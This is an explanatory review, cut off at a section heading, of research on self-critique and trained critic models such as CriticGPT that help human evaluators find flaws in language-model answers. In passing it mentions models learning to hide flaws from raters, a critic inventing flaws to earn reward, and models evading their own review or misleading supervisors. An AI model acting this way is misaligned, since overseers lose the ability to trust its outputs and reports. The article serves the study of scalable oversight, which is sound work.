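# Self-critique and separately trained critic models as aids to human evaluators

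## What a critic does for a human evaluator, and what can make it separate

Companies that develop language models pay people to judge the models' answers. They use the judgements to train later models and to check the current one. These human evaluators miss many flaws, so developers have begun to show them critiques, which are model-written statements of what is wrong with an answer. The critique can come from the model that wrote the answer (the author model), a model specially trained to criticise, or a model from a different family. Researchers disagree about which of these helps evaluators most, partly because people use the word "separate" loosely when they describe critics.

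### Why evaluators miss flaws

The best-known use of human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person compares several answers to the same request. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such preferences, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". They also trace human judgement into the filtering of training data and into constitutional AI, in which a model grades answers against written principles.

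Any error the evaluator overlooks passes into the training signal. If evaluators keep preferring fluent answers with hidden errors to duller correct ones, training pushes the model towards fluent answers with hidden errors. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives this as the reason for building critics. The problem also grows as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) points out that a more accurate model makes subtler mistakes.

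The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A user asks for a history of the Suez Canal, and the author model returns 1,500 words with twenty citations. In the third paragraph, the model writes that the canal opened in 1867, but it opened in 1869. In the eighth, the model writes that the canal cut the voyage from London to Bombay by roughly 40 percent, and cites a web page about the canal company's finances that gives no distances. The figure may well be right, but the citation does not support it.

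The evaluator has perhaps twenty minutes and doesn't know which of a hundred statements to doubt. Citations probably make it harder to tell. In a live question-answering experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*) found that people trusted answers more when citations were present, even random ones. Trust fell among participants who checked the citations.

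Experience and time don't solve the problem either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review code written by a model. The reviewers took a median of fifty minutes per example and still caught far fewer planted bugs than models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews with few comments, then to gaps in knowledge (of a particular software library, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Shi and colleagues had committees of three raters judge 3,957 items from tasks relevant to AI safety, and the unassisted committees got 62.5 percent right. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so this figure doesn't estimate everyday accuracy.

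### From a search to a check

A critique gives the evaluator a specific claim to check. Given the comment "paragraph three dates the opening to 1867, but the canal opened in November 1869", the evaluator can look up the date in a minute. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) assume that confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one. They compare this to complexity theory, where checking a proposed solution can take far less work than producing it.

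Some support comes from mathematics, although models rather than people did the checking. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models to review written proofs. They report that it is easier to check whether an alleged problem is real than to find problems, and that models need fewer examples to learn this checking. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic labelling process based on this difference replaced their human annotators.

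The assumption does not always hold. Saunders and colleagues give the example of an answer about how to solve climate change, where a critique may raise economic questions as hard as the original one. Other flaws are spread across many parts of an answer, so no single comment can point to them. A short comment can also take a long time to confirm. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the automatic code reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz recalls dismissing one of the reviewer's comments as wrong and learning only after an hour of investigation that it was right.

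For that reason the OpenAI team weighs each possible comment by its expected value to the reader:

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the comment is right, $S$ the harm that a true finding prevents, $V$ the value of the reader's time spent checking it, and $F$ the damage done by a wrong report. The comment on the canal's date passes easily. A comment that the prose is a little dry may be true, but it would then be a nitpick, a true complaint that takes up attention and prevents almost no harm.

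### What each critic would hand over

A verifier gives the evaluator the least information. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). For the canal answer it would return 0. That is enough for a program choosing among several answers, but a person would still have to search 1,500 words to find what is wrong.

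In a self-critique, the author model might write that the answer neglects the crisis of 1956 and that the opening date should be 1869. It will correct the date only if the wrong year was a slip. If it learned the wrong year in training, it will probably miss the error when it rereads the answer. A trained critic is a model fine-tuned to write critiques. It might follow the format of CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues built to review code, and quote the words "opened in 1867", attach a comment, and go on to the next doubtful passage. An outside critic, built on a different base model from the author's, could write the same kind of critique. Its advantage, if any, is that it may have learned the right year where the author model learned the wrong one.

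For all three, anything the critic writes about the cited page is a guess unless it can open that page.

A critic can also reach a correct verdict but give a wrong explanation. Shao and colleagues at first rewarded their proof reviewer only for giving a score close to the human experts' score. They saw that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof while listing flaws it had invented. So they trained another model to judge whether the listed flaws existed, and added its judgement to the reward. The added model's average grade for the quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Much of the recent evidence on which models should check which concerns verifiers. It applies only indirectly to critiques written for people, because a verifier can reach the right verdict for reasons that would lead a person to look in the wrong place.

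### Five kinds of separation

The easiest way to separate a critic is to run it in a new session, where it sees the answer without the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs and had one model review them in fresh sessions and in the original ones. The reviews scored an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, both defined below) of 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7 percent. A program scored the reviews by matching their findings to the list of planted errors, so the study measured the critiques themselves and not their effect on a reader.

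A critic with a different training objective has had training in criticism that the author model has not had, though both may have started as the same network.

A critic has different base weights when it was trained from a different pretrained model. Lu and colleagues distinguish between a model checking itself, checking models from its own family, and checking models from other families. Models in the same family may share blind spots. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) includes a term for errors about which a whole family of critics has no signal, and adding more critics from that family does not help catch them. Song (2026) cautions in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that even models from different companies may have learned from similar data and may make the same mistakes.

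Different evidence or tools would settle whether the cited page supports the sentence about the canal. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole code repository and run the code. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied people vetting AI-generated answers with the full source text, retrieved passages from it, or a model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. With passages, they worked faster than with the full text and did about as well. With the explanation, they were also quick, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. This suggests that a critic of the canal answer would do better to quote the cited page than just to assert that it doesn't support the sentence.

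A critic can also be separate because it is trained on a different reward, and this matters mainly because it can determine whether the model loses reward for admitting a flaw. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that answers a request and then, in the same conversation, reports whether the answer followed its instructions. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone, and nothing in the report can lower the reward for the answer. The weights and context are the same for both tasks, and only the reward differs. *RLAC* (2025) instead trains the critic and the answering model against each other. The critic names a requirement that the answer probably fails, an external validator decides whether it does, and both are trained on the result.

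OpenAI's two best-known critics fall in different places on this grid.

| Kind of separation | Model of Saunders and colleagues (2022) | CriticGPT (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In effect yes: its input is a passage, a question and an answer | Yes: its input is a question and an answer |
| Training objective | Same: one model learned to answer and to critique | Different: its reinforcement learning used only requests for critiques |
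| Base weights | Same | Same starting checkpoint as ChatGPT |
| Evidence or tools | The passage that the answer summarises | None beyond the question and answer |
| Reward | None: it learned by imitating human examples | Human rankings of critiques, through a reward model trained partly on ChatGPT data |

Saunders and colleagues deliberately trained answering and critiquing together. With "no capability asymmetry" between the two, they expected the critic to "know" about any mistake that the answering model "knew" about. CriticGPT was a separate model from ChatGPT, but the two started from the same checkpoint and differed only in later training. Its successor, the code reviewer of Trębacz and colleagues, is less separate in that it is the same underlying model as the code generator, set to a different task, but more separate in that it has tools CriticGPT lacked.

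Experiments often change several of these things at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared coding agents that checked their own work with agents whose work went to a "separate critic". Review by the critic raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points over agents without added checks. The critic was a different model from each agent it reviewed, started in a fresh context and ran its own tests in the agent's workspace. Its findings went back to the agent, not to a person. The gain is substantial, but the design cannot show which difference produced it. Song acknowledges a similar problem in the second study, where a new reviewer model also differs in ability and system instructions.

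### Counting what critics and verifiers get wrong

Take 100 answers, of which 40 contain exactly one serious flaw and 60 are sound. The counts below are invented.

| Event | Count | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts a flawed answer | 10 of 40 flawed answers | False acceptance rate: 25% |
| Verifier rejects a sound answer | 6 of 60 sound answers | False rejection rate: 10% |
| Critic reports the serious flaw | 30 of 40 real flaws | Recall: 75% |
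| Critic's report names a serious flaw | 30 of 50 reports | Precision: 60% |
| Critic's report names a flaw that does not exist | 15 of 50 reports | Hallucinated flaws: 30% |
| Critic's report is true but trivial | 5 of 50 reports | Nitpicks: 10% |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. A critic can usually raise its recall by reporting more problems, but this lowers its precision. Precision also depends on whether nitpicks count as valid. If they did, this critic's precision would be 70 percent.

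Related papers use the term "false positive" in opposite senses. Lu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that a checker accepts as right. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* and Song use it for a complaint about a valid claim, and in OpenAI's work on confessions it means confessing to a fault that did not occur. A high false positive rate can therefore indicate either a lenient checker or an overzealous one, depending on the paper. Using "false acceptance" for the first sense and "hallucinated flaw" for the second avoids the confusion.

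### The three positions

Supporters of self-critique hold that the model that wrote an answer is its natural critic, because it can already draw on any information it has about the answer's flaws. Supporters of trained critics hold that finding serious flaws and stating them so that a person can check them is a separate skill, which a model acquires only by being trained for it. Supporters of outside critics hold that a model with the same weights as the author will tend to share its errors and favour its reasoning, so the evaluator needs a critic with a different origin.

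## The case for letting the author model criticise itself

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model can usefully critique its own answers because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is their reply to a common objection, which they raise themselves, that a model able to see a flaw in its answer could have avoided it. Supporters of self-critique add that a model reviewing its own answer knows at least as much as the author, because it is the author. The first claim can fail on some tasks. The second is nearly true by definition, but it is unclear how much that knowledge helps.

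### Why checking might be easier than writing

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve and almost no work to check. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2022 study, defends the principle at greater length in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He notes that people can tell who is winning a match they could never play in and compare phones they could never build. He also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet reviewing committees agree 77 percent of the time on whether to accept it. That figure somewhat overstates how reliable the reviewers are, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, and two committees can agree on a paper and both be wrong.

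Language models may also find checking easier than writing because of how they generate text. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution as a path from the given facts to a conclusion. To write the solution, a model has to find a whole coherent path while producing one word or fragment at a time, which makes long arguments hard to keep consistent. To check the solution, it only has to test whether a given path is valid. This is an intuition rather than a measured result, and it fits reasoning problems best, because they contain everything needed for the check. It applies less well to a fact such as the canal's opening date, which nobody can derive from the rest of the answer.

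An experiment with 32 graduates, reported in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), gives the principle some support. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from scratch. Others assessed two people's worked answers and then gave their own. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66 percent for those answering and 83 percent for those assessing, in almost the same time. But the assessors had also seen two earlier attempts. When the researchers equalised the total effort by taking majority votes, accuracy in mathematics was 82 percent for answers and 87 percent for assessments. On visual puzzles the advantage disappeared, with 78 percent for answers and 77 percent for assessments.

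Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a file contains an encrypted dog is very hard. Text written to deceive may also be much harder to check than ordinary text. If a reviewer is afraid to run a suspicious program, rewriting it could take less work than finding the malicious code in it.

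The conjecture that P is not equal to NP doesn't establish that checking a language model's answer is generally easier than producing it, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the conjecture implies nothing about how many of the requests people make to language models resemble those problems.

Saunders and colleagues use complexity theory for a narrower purpose, to describe what a critic adds. They treat the evaluator as a computer that can do only a modest amount of work. An evaluator who judges answers unaided can supervise problems whose solutions are quick to check. With a critic's help, the evaluator only has to recognise a valid critique on seeing one. The problem is then to find an answer $A$ that no critique $C$ defeats:

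$$\exists A\ \forall C:\ \text{the evaluator does not recognise } C \text{ as a valid critique of } A$$

Computer scientists generally believe that problems of this form lie outside NP. However, the condition covers every possible critique, while a real evaluator sees only those the critic finds. A flawed answer passes if the critic is too weak to find the decisive critique.

### The same knowledge on both sides

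A critic less capable than the author might not understand an answer well enough to find its faults. Self-critique guards against this by giving the critic all of the author's knowledge and ability. OpenAI considers matching the critic's ability to the author's especially important for models that might try to mislead their supervisors, and wants "equally smart" assistants to point out what people miss.

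A model that criticises its own work has only the knowledge it had when writing it. The argument is therefore strongest for slips, omissions and departures from a source that the model can reread, and weakest for false facts that it learned in training, such as a wrong date for the canal. The argument also covers only what a model could report, and a model may detect flaws without reporting them.

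### One model, six tasks

OpenAI's researchers trained one model to do every task in their experiment, so that the critic would know what the author knew. The basic task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The researchers then defined five further tasks based on the same material.

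| Task | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Question | Answer |
| Detecting flaws | Question and answer | Yes or no: does the answer have flaws? |
| Critiquing | Question and answer | A statement of a flaw |
| Judging critiques | Question, answer and critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
| Revising with a critique | Question, answer and critique | A new answer that deals with the critique |
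| Revising directly | Question and answer | A better answer |

In one example, the question asks for the setting of a story about an unusually quiet king. The answer places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer names Minecraft.

The researchers collected the data in three rounds, and after each one they trained a model on all the tasks collected so far. In the first round, contractors wrote questions and answers. In the second, contractors read the model's answers, marked whether each had flaws, wrote critiques and revised the answers. In the third, they judged whether critiques written by the model were valid and helpful. The final training set for summarisation included about 6,200 answers, 15,300 critiques and 41,700 judgements of critiques.

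All of this was supervised learning, so the model learned to reproduce what the contractors had written. It was not rewarded for critiques that exposed more serious flaws or persuaded more readers. The researchers note that a model trained this way is unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. The yes-or-no tasks also let the researchers compute a helpfulness score for each critique, by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no", and put the most promising critiques first.

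### The assistance experiment

The main experiment measured critiques read by people. Each contractor received a question, a summary and the passage it was based on, which was between 1,500 and 2,900 words long. Contractors had no time limit and had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed to. They also graded how severe each flaw was and rated the summary from 1 to 7.

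Half of the evaluators worked alone. The other half saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score, with the scores shown. They could click to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it.

The model wrote some of the summaries, and a contractor wrote others honestly. The same contractor also wrote misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that would be hard to spot, and recorded what the flaw was. Each of the three kinds of summary was used with and without help, which made six conditions. For every question, six different contractors took one condition each.

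Contractors helped by model critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than those without help, and they found more in all three kinds of summary. They took about as long, apart from the extra time needed to write more critiques. They edited only 15.3 percent of the model critiques they used.

| Measure | Kind of summary | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in which the contractor found a flaw | Written by the model | 54% | 78% |
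| Mean rating out of 7 | Written by the model | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | Misleading | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Critiques judged valid by the summary's writer | Misleading | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | Misleading | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

Contractors who see eight critiques of a summary may simply accept bad ones, and a longer list of flaws would then be no improvement. The misleading summaries help check for this because somebody knew what the real flaw was. The share of valid critiques barely fell, from 73 to 71 percent, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. The ± figures are one standard error. If the groups are independent, the 18-point gain on planted flaws is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real but imprecisely measured.

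In one published sample, a contractor had planted in a summary the false claim that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by judges. The evaluator working alone complained only that the summary left out some of the ministry's duties and those of the prosecutor's office. The evaluator with help chose a model-written critique of the planted error.

Contractors also found more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier trial, they found 0.74 flaws per summary unaided, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight, taking about six minutes in every case.

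### Larger models as authors and critics

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models of increasing ability to test whether self-critique becomes less useful as models improve and their answers become harder to criticise. Contractors rated the stronger models' critiques of their own summaries as helpful more often, because critiquing ability had grown faster than the difficulty of finding flaws. The share of summaries in which contractors found no flaw rose from under 15 percent for the weakest models to over 30 percent for the best. Even among summaries with known flaws, those written by stronger models were harder to criticise.

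Results were less consistent on four artificial tasks where a program could check every critique: adding six-digit numbers, sorting words alphabetically, solving logic formulas and answering reading-comprehension questions. The researchers write that they have "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". They also did not know whether the trend would survive reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. An author model rewarded when people find no flaws in its answers could learn to hide flaws faster than the critic learns to find them.

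The larger models could also use their critiques to improve their own summaries, which the small ones could not. But the critiques helped only when the researchers generated several and kept the one with the best helpfulness score. Asking the model for eight revisions without any critique, and keeping the best, may have worked better. The written critique was therefore perhaps unnecessary for improving the summaries, but a human evaluator needs it to know where to look.

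### What the experiment leaves open

The best-verified result comes from misleading summaries that contractors wrote, so strictly it is not about self-critique. For the model's own summaries, the evidence is the rise from 54 to 78 percent and the fall in ratings, but nobody had an independent record of the flaws in those summaries. Both changes would also appear if evaluators had merely become stricter.

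The researchers acknowledge that some of the critiques found with assistance were unimportant or nitpicking. Critiques of minor flaws increased the most, although those of major and critical flaws rose too. For one published sample, a summary about former US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, the model produced five distinct critiques, all about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", including one that proposed adding an "l". A contractor marked three of the five as helpful.

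The evaluators were fallible. Two contractors ranking the same answers or critiques agreed only about 75 percent of the time. In another sample, a contractor who had help marked a critical factual error in a summary and then rated the summary 7 out of 7.

Summarising a short passage is also easy to judge. The task took people ten minutes at most, so a careful evaluator could have found most of the flaws alone. Leike calls the result "surprisingly strong" for a model no better than people at the task, but suggests that the contractors may not have been very careful. If so, the critiques made up for inattention, which is a real problem in paid evaluation but not the reason subtle errors by advanced models are hard to catch.

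Contractors still rated human-written critiques as helpful substantially more often than model-written ones. An earlier experiment asked evaluators to choose the better of two answers and took the consensus of five unassisted people as the truth. Human-written critiques made a single evaluator significantly more accurate, while model-written critiques produced a small improvement that could have been noise. The researchers dropped this design because it needed too much labour.

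The study also did not compare self-critique with an outside critic. It did pair critic and author models with different abilities, but all of the models came from OpenAI and learned to critique from the same human examples. The experiment shows that self-critique can be better than no help, but not that the author model is the best critic to use.

### Stronger models since 2022

Most later studies leave out the human reader. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model's critique of its own solution led it to a better final answer on eight sets of mathematics and science questions. Five of the six models got worse, losing between 1.8 and 5.1 percentage points on average. Most of these five corrected few wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones. The exception was o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, which gained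 3.3 points.

That exception needs some care, because much of o1-mini's gain came from two question sets on which its first answers were unusually poor. On College Math it rose from 20 to 44 percent, while the other models had started between 40 and 46. On two sets that demand specialist knowledge it lost 23 and 28 points. All six models were better at correcting other models' wrong solutions than their own, but this comparison favours correcting another model's work. A model's own wrong answers come from questions it has just failed, whereas the questions another model failed may be easy for it.

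Newer reasoning models are better at verifying their own work. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, took 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions and collected proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps as right or wrong. Each model then marked its own proofs. On nearly every problem, the models marked a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

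The test is less demanding than it sounds. A verifier that approved every step would be right about all the sound ones, so its score would exactly equal the share of steps written correctly. Anything above that comes from this difference:

$$\text{verification rate} - \text{solve rate} = \frac{\text{errors caught} - \text{sound steps rejected}}{\text{all steps}}$$

The result therefore means that the models reported more real errors than false ones, which is useful, but they could still have missed a large share of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4, in particular, approved the great majority of steps regardless of their author. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own proofs. This may be because Gemini's mistakes were the hardest to see, rather than because it was lenient with itself, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs.

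Training a model to check its own work can improve both its checking and its answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained three models only to judge whether their own solutions were right. Across six benchmarks, these models then solved problems about as well as models trained only to solve them, and sometimes better, with much shorter reasoning. Shao and colleagues alternated between improving their model's checking of proofs and using the better checking to improve its proofs. They also rewarded the model for finding and fixing problems before it submitted a proof. Both studies support training one network to answer and criticise together, but neither tested whether a person could use what the model wrote.

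Wen and colleagues tested self-critiques with people. They had models of two sizes answer mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of the participants, then criticise their own answers. On the mathematics questions, people working alone scored 44 percent. Those who read the larger model's answers scored 69 percent, and those who also read its self-critiques scored 70 percent, a difference of one question in 64. The smaller model's self-critiques seemed to help more on the English questions, raising people's scores from 59 to 67 percent. Most of the benefit to people thus came from seeing the answers, and the self-critiques added a little. The larger model itself gained almost nothing from self-critique, scoring 63 percent at first, 62 after one round and 64 after a second.

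### One model to build and maintain

Self-critique appeals to developers partly because they need no second model and may not even need special training. Saunders and colleagues found that an ordinary instruction-following model, with no training in critique, wrote surprisingly helpful critiques when asked, though it wrote fewer helpful ones than the model they had trained to critique. That training took several rounds of data collection and tens of thousands of human judgements, but the author model learned to critique alongside its other tasks.

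The other practical advantage is that the critic improves whenever the author does. A separate critic can fall behind, which matters if weak models can't find strong models' mistakes. Pandit and colleagues saw something similar among their verifiers. Weaker models marked more steps as correct, and some of the weakest approved nearly everything. When the author is the best model available, any outside critic will be weaker in general ability, so the author may be the safest critic.

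A generally capable model can still be bad at checking work, though. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote more than half of its proof steps correctly but was poor at identifying the wrong ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) questions the common practice of always using the strongest model as the verifier, and argues for studying verification as a capability distinct from generation. Using the same model as author and critic guarantees that the critic has the author's knowledge, but not that it is good at criticism.

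OpenAI's automatic code reviewer is the largest practical trial of using one underlying model both to write code and to critique it for people. Trębacz and colleagues expect the writer and the reviewer to improve in parallel because they share that model. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46 percent of those comments led to a further edit, compared with 53 percent of its comments on changes written by people. An edit doesn't prove that a comment was right, but programmers evidently found many of the comments worth acting on. Because the reviewer was trained specifically in code review, these figures support sharing a base model more than they support asking an author model without that training to check itself.

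They also tested how much computation the reviewer needed, using bugs that people had already confirmed. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs, as one would expect if checking is easier than writing. It consistently found more of the known bugs in human code than in code written by Codex, and its performance fell faster on the Codex code when it was given less computation. They suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. They also watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own review. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to edits in Codex's code and in human code.

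## The case for a critic trained for the job

Developers train assistants mainly to give answers that people approve of. A model can learn to do this well without learning to find the worst error in an answer or to describe that error so that someone else can confirm it. Supporters of trained critics therefore expect that rewarding a model for criticism will teach it to find flaws it would miss if only asked to look. OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT, is the main test of this idea with human judges. It beat a counterpart that was not trained for criticism in most comparisons, but the experiment does not show whether the critic has to be a separate model.

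### What models learn without critique training

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that existing models, when critiquing mathematical solutions, tended to repeat the solution's reasoning and then approve it. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to check each step from a second angle and to question its own first verdict. Its F1 score for locating errors rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after it learned to imitate 4,500 long critiques written by a model ten times larger, and to 63.5 with reinforcement learning added. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the larger model's mathematical ability.

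Their own showcase example gives reason to be cautious about such scores. The problem asks for four consecutive even numbers whose sum is a perfect square, $y^2$. One step concludes that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model approves this step, while the trained critic rejects it, arguing at length that $y$ need only be even. But the conclusion is true. For example, 6, 8, 10 and 12 add up to 36, so $y$ is 6, and 4 and 8 are both divisible by 4. Training had made the critic more willing to challenge steps, but in this case it overlooked that the four numbers are themselves even.

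Ordinary training teaches some criticism. *CriticBench* (2024), a test of how well models answer, criticise and correct, found that Phi-2, a small model, criticised worse than other models that answered about equally well. This suggests that skill at answering does not guarantee equal skill at criticising. Within the Llama family, however, models that had been through RLHF consistently criticised better than those that had not. The benchmark counts a critique as good whenever its verdict is right, and Tang and colleagues object that this passes some poor critiques. In their tests only o1-mini gained from self-critique, so training in long reasoning may also teach part of the skill. The case for special training therefore depends on experiments showing that it teaches criticism better than other training does.

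### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues took requests from OpenAI's RLHF data, along with the Python code ChatGPT wrote in reply. They paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into the code, a step they call tampering. In their example, a function should return several separate empty lists, but the contractor changes one line so that it returns the same list several times. The output looks identical, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The contractor then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

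Contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic model, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, missed other severe problems, and contained nitpicks or invented problems, as well as on its concision and overall quality. Judging from the researchers' token counts, there were about 7,300 tampered answers.

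The remaining steps applied ordinary RLHF to critiques. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which critiques contractors would rank highest, then trained the critic against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the model. Unlike the critic of Saunders and colleagues, which only imitated contractors, CriticGPT could earn a high reward for a critique better than any contractor's, provided that the reward model scored it as better.

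### Why the researchers planted bugs

Training a critic on human ratings seems circular, because developers build critics to catch flaws that people miss and then ask people which critiques are good. Suppose an evaluator compares two critiques of the invented canal history. One corrects the opening date, and the other complains elegantly that the answer neglects the crisis of 1956. An evaluator who doesn't know the date may well prefer the elegant complaint, but one who had personally changed the date from 1869 to 1867 would know at once which critique had found the serious error.

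Planting a bug gives the rater a known flaw to check critiques against. Without one, McAleese and colleagues expected raters to be swayed by style, struggle with obscure claims, and overlook problems that every critique had missed. Consistent with this, their contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, but agreed much more often when they had a description of a planted bug. Planted bugs also help because many ordinary answers contain no severe flaw and so teach a critic little.

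The researchers also trained critics only on ratings of unmodified code. These critics did far worse, both on planted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model. Leaving out the tampered code may also have left less data to train on. GPT-4 judged this comparison, using the form that contractors used elsewhere, and the researchers didn't follow up with a human evaluation. The result supports planting bugs, but less firmly than the human comparisons support CriticGPT as a whole.

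### CriticGPT against ChatGPT and human reviewers

The most useful comparison for choosing a critic is between the trained critic and ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. The ChatGPT condition is close to self-critique in a fresh context, though the version that reviewed a piece of code may have been different from the one that wrote it. No other published experiment with human raters comes closer to directly comparing self-critique with a trained critic.

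The resemblance also depends on who introduced the bug. When a contractor has planted it, ChatGPT is looking for somebody else's mistake in its own code. The researchers therefore used a second set of answers with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had noticed. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and could see a description of the known bug. The ranges below extend about one standard error in each direction.

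| Comparison | Bugs | How often raters preferred CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|
| With prompted ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% (59.6 to 65.8) |
| With human reviewers | Natural | 62.8% (60.5 to 65.1) |
| With human reviewers | Planted | More than 80% |

A preference of 62.7 percent for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's is about four standard errors above an even split, so the advantage is very unlikely to be chance. The advantage is moderate, since ChatGPT's critique won more than a third of the time, with ties counted as half. OpenAI attributes the preference partly to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated flaws, so the preference rate doesn't show that CriticGPT found more bugs in the same proportion of comparisons.

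Much of the advantage over people did not require special training. On planted bugs, raters preferred critiques from both prompted ChatGPT and the trained critic to those from human reviewers, and both models caught far more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues note that some people could surely outperform the models. But their reviewers were a representative sample of the experienced contractors OpenAI was paying to judge ChatGPT's answers, so this is the relevant comparison for a developer deciding whether to give those contractors a critic.

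### How much of the gain came from training

The version of CriticGPT in the table also had the advantage of search. For each answer, it searched 28 sampled critiques for one that the reward model scored highly, while ChatGPT simply wrote a critique. The 62.7 percent therefore reflects both training and search.

To isolate the effect of critique training, the researchers compared CriticGPT without search to prompted ChatGPT at a range of model sizes, the largest using as much pre-training computation as GPT-4. On planted bugs, contractors substantially preferred CriticGPT's critiques across the range, and CriticGPT missed fewer bugs. Prompted ChatGPT also missed fewer bugs as model size increased. By extending that trend, the researchers estimated that a model without critique training would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT.

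This figure is striking for a developer because collecting critique data costs far less than increasing pre-training 30-fold. But it is a rough extrapolation beyond the largest model available, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on. CriticGPT's advantage was smaller elsewhere.

On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, meaning its critiques more often left out a clear and severe problem. The researchers give two reasons. Training had made CriticGPT more conservative, so it made fewer claims and a larger share of them were right, and the production version of ChatGPT had received much more data and computation in its later training than CriticGPT had.

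To control for training computation, the researchers trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, for about as long as CriticGPT and with similar settings. CriticGPT without search had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than this version. This is probably the study's best evidence that critique data teaches criticism better than ordinary assistant data, because the comparison excludes search and roughly equalises the training. However, a lightly trained specialist may still find no more bugs than the developer's best general assistant, which is the model the developer would otherwise use.

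### Planted bugs and natural bugs

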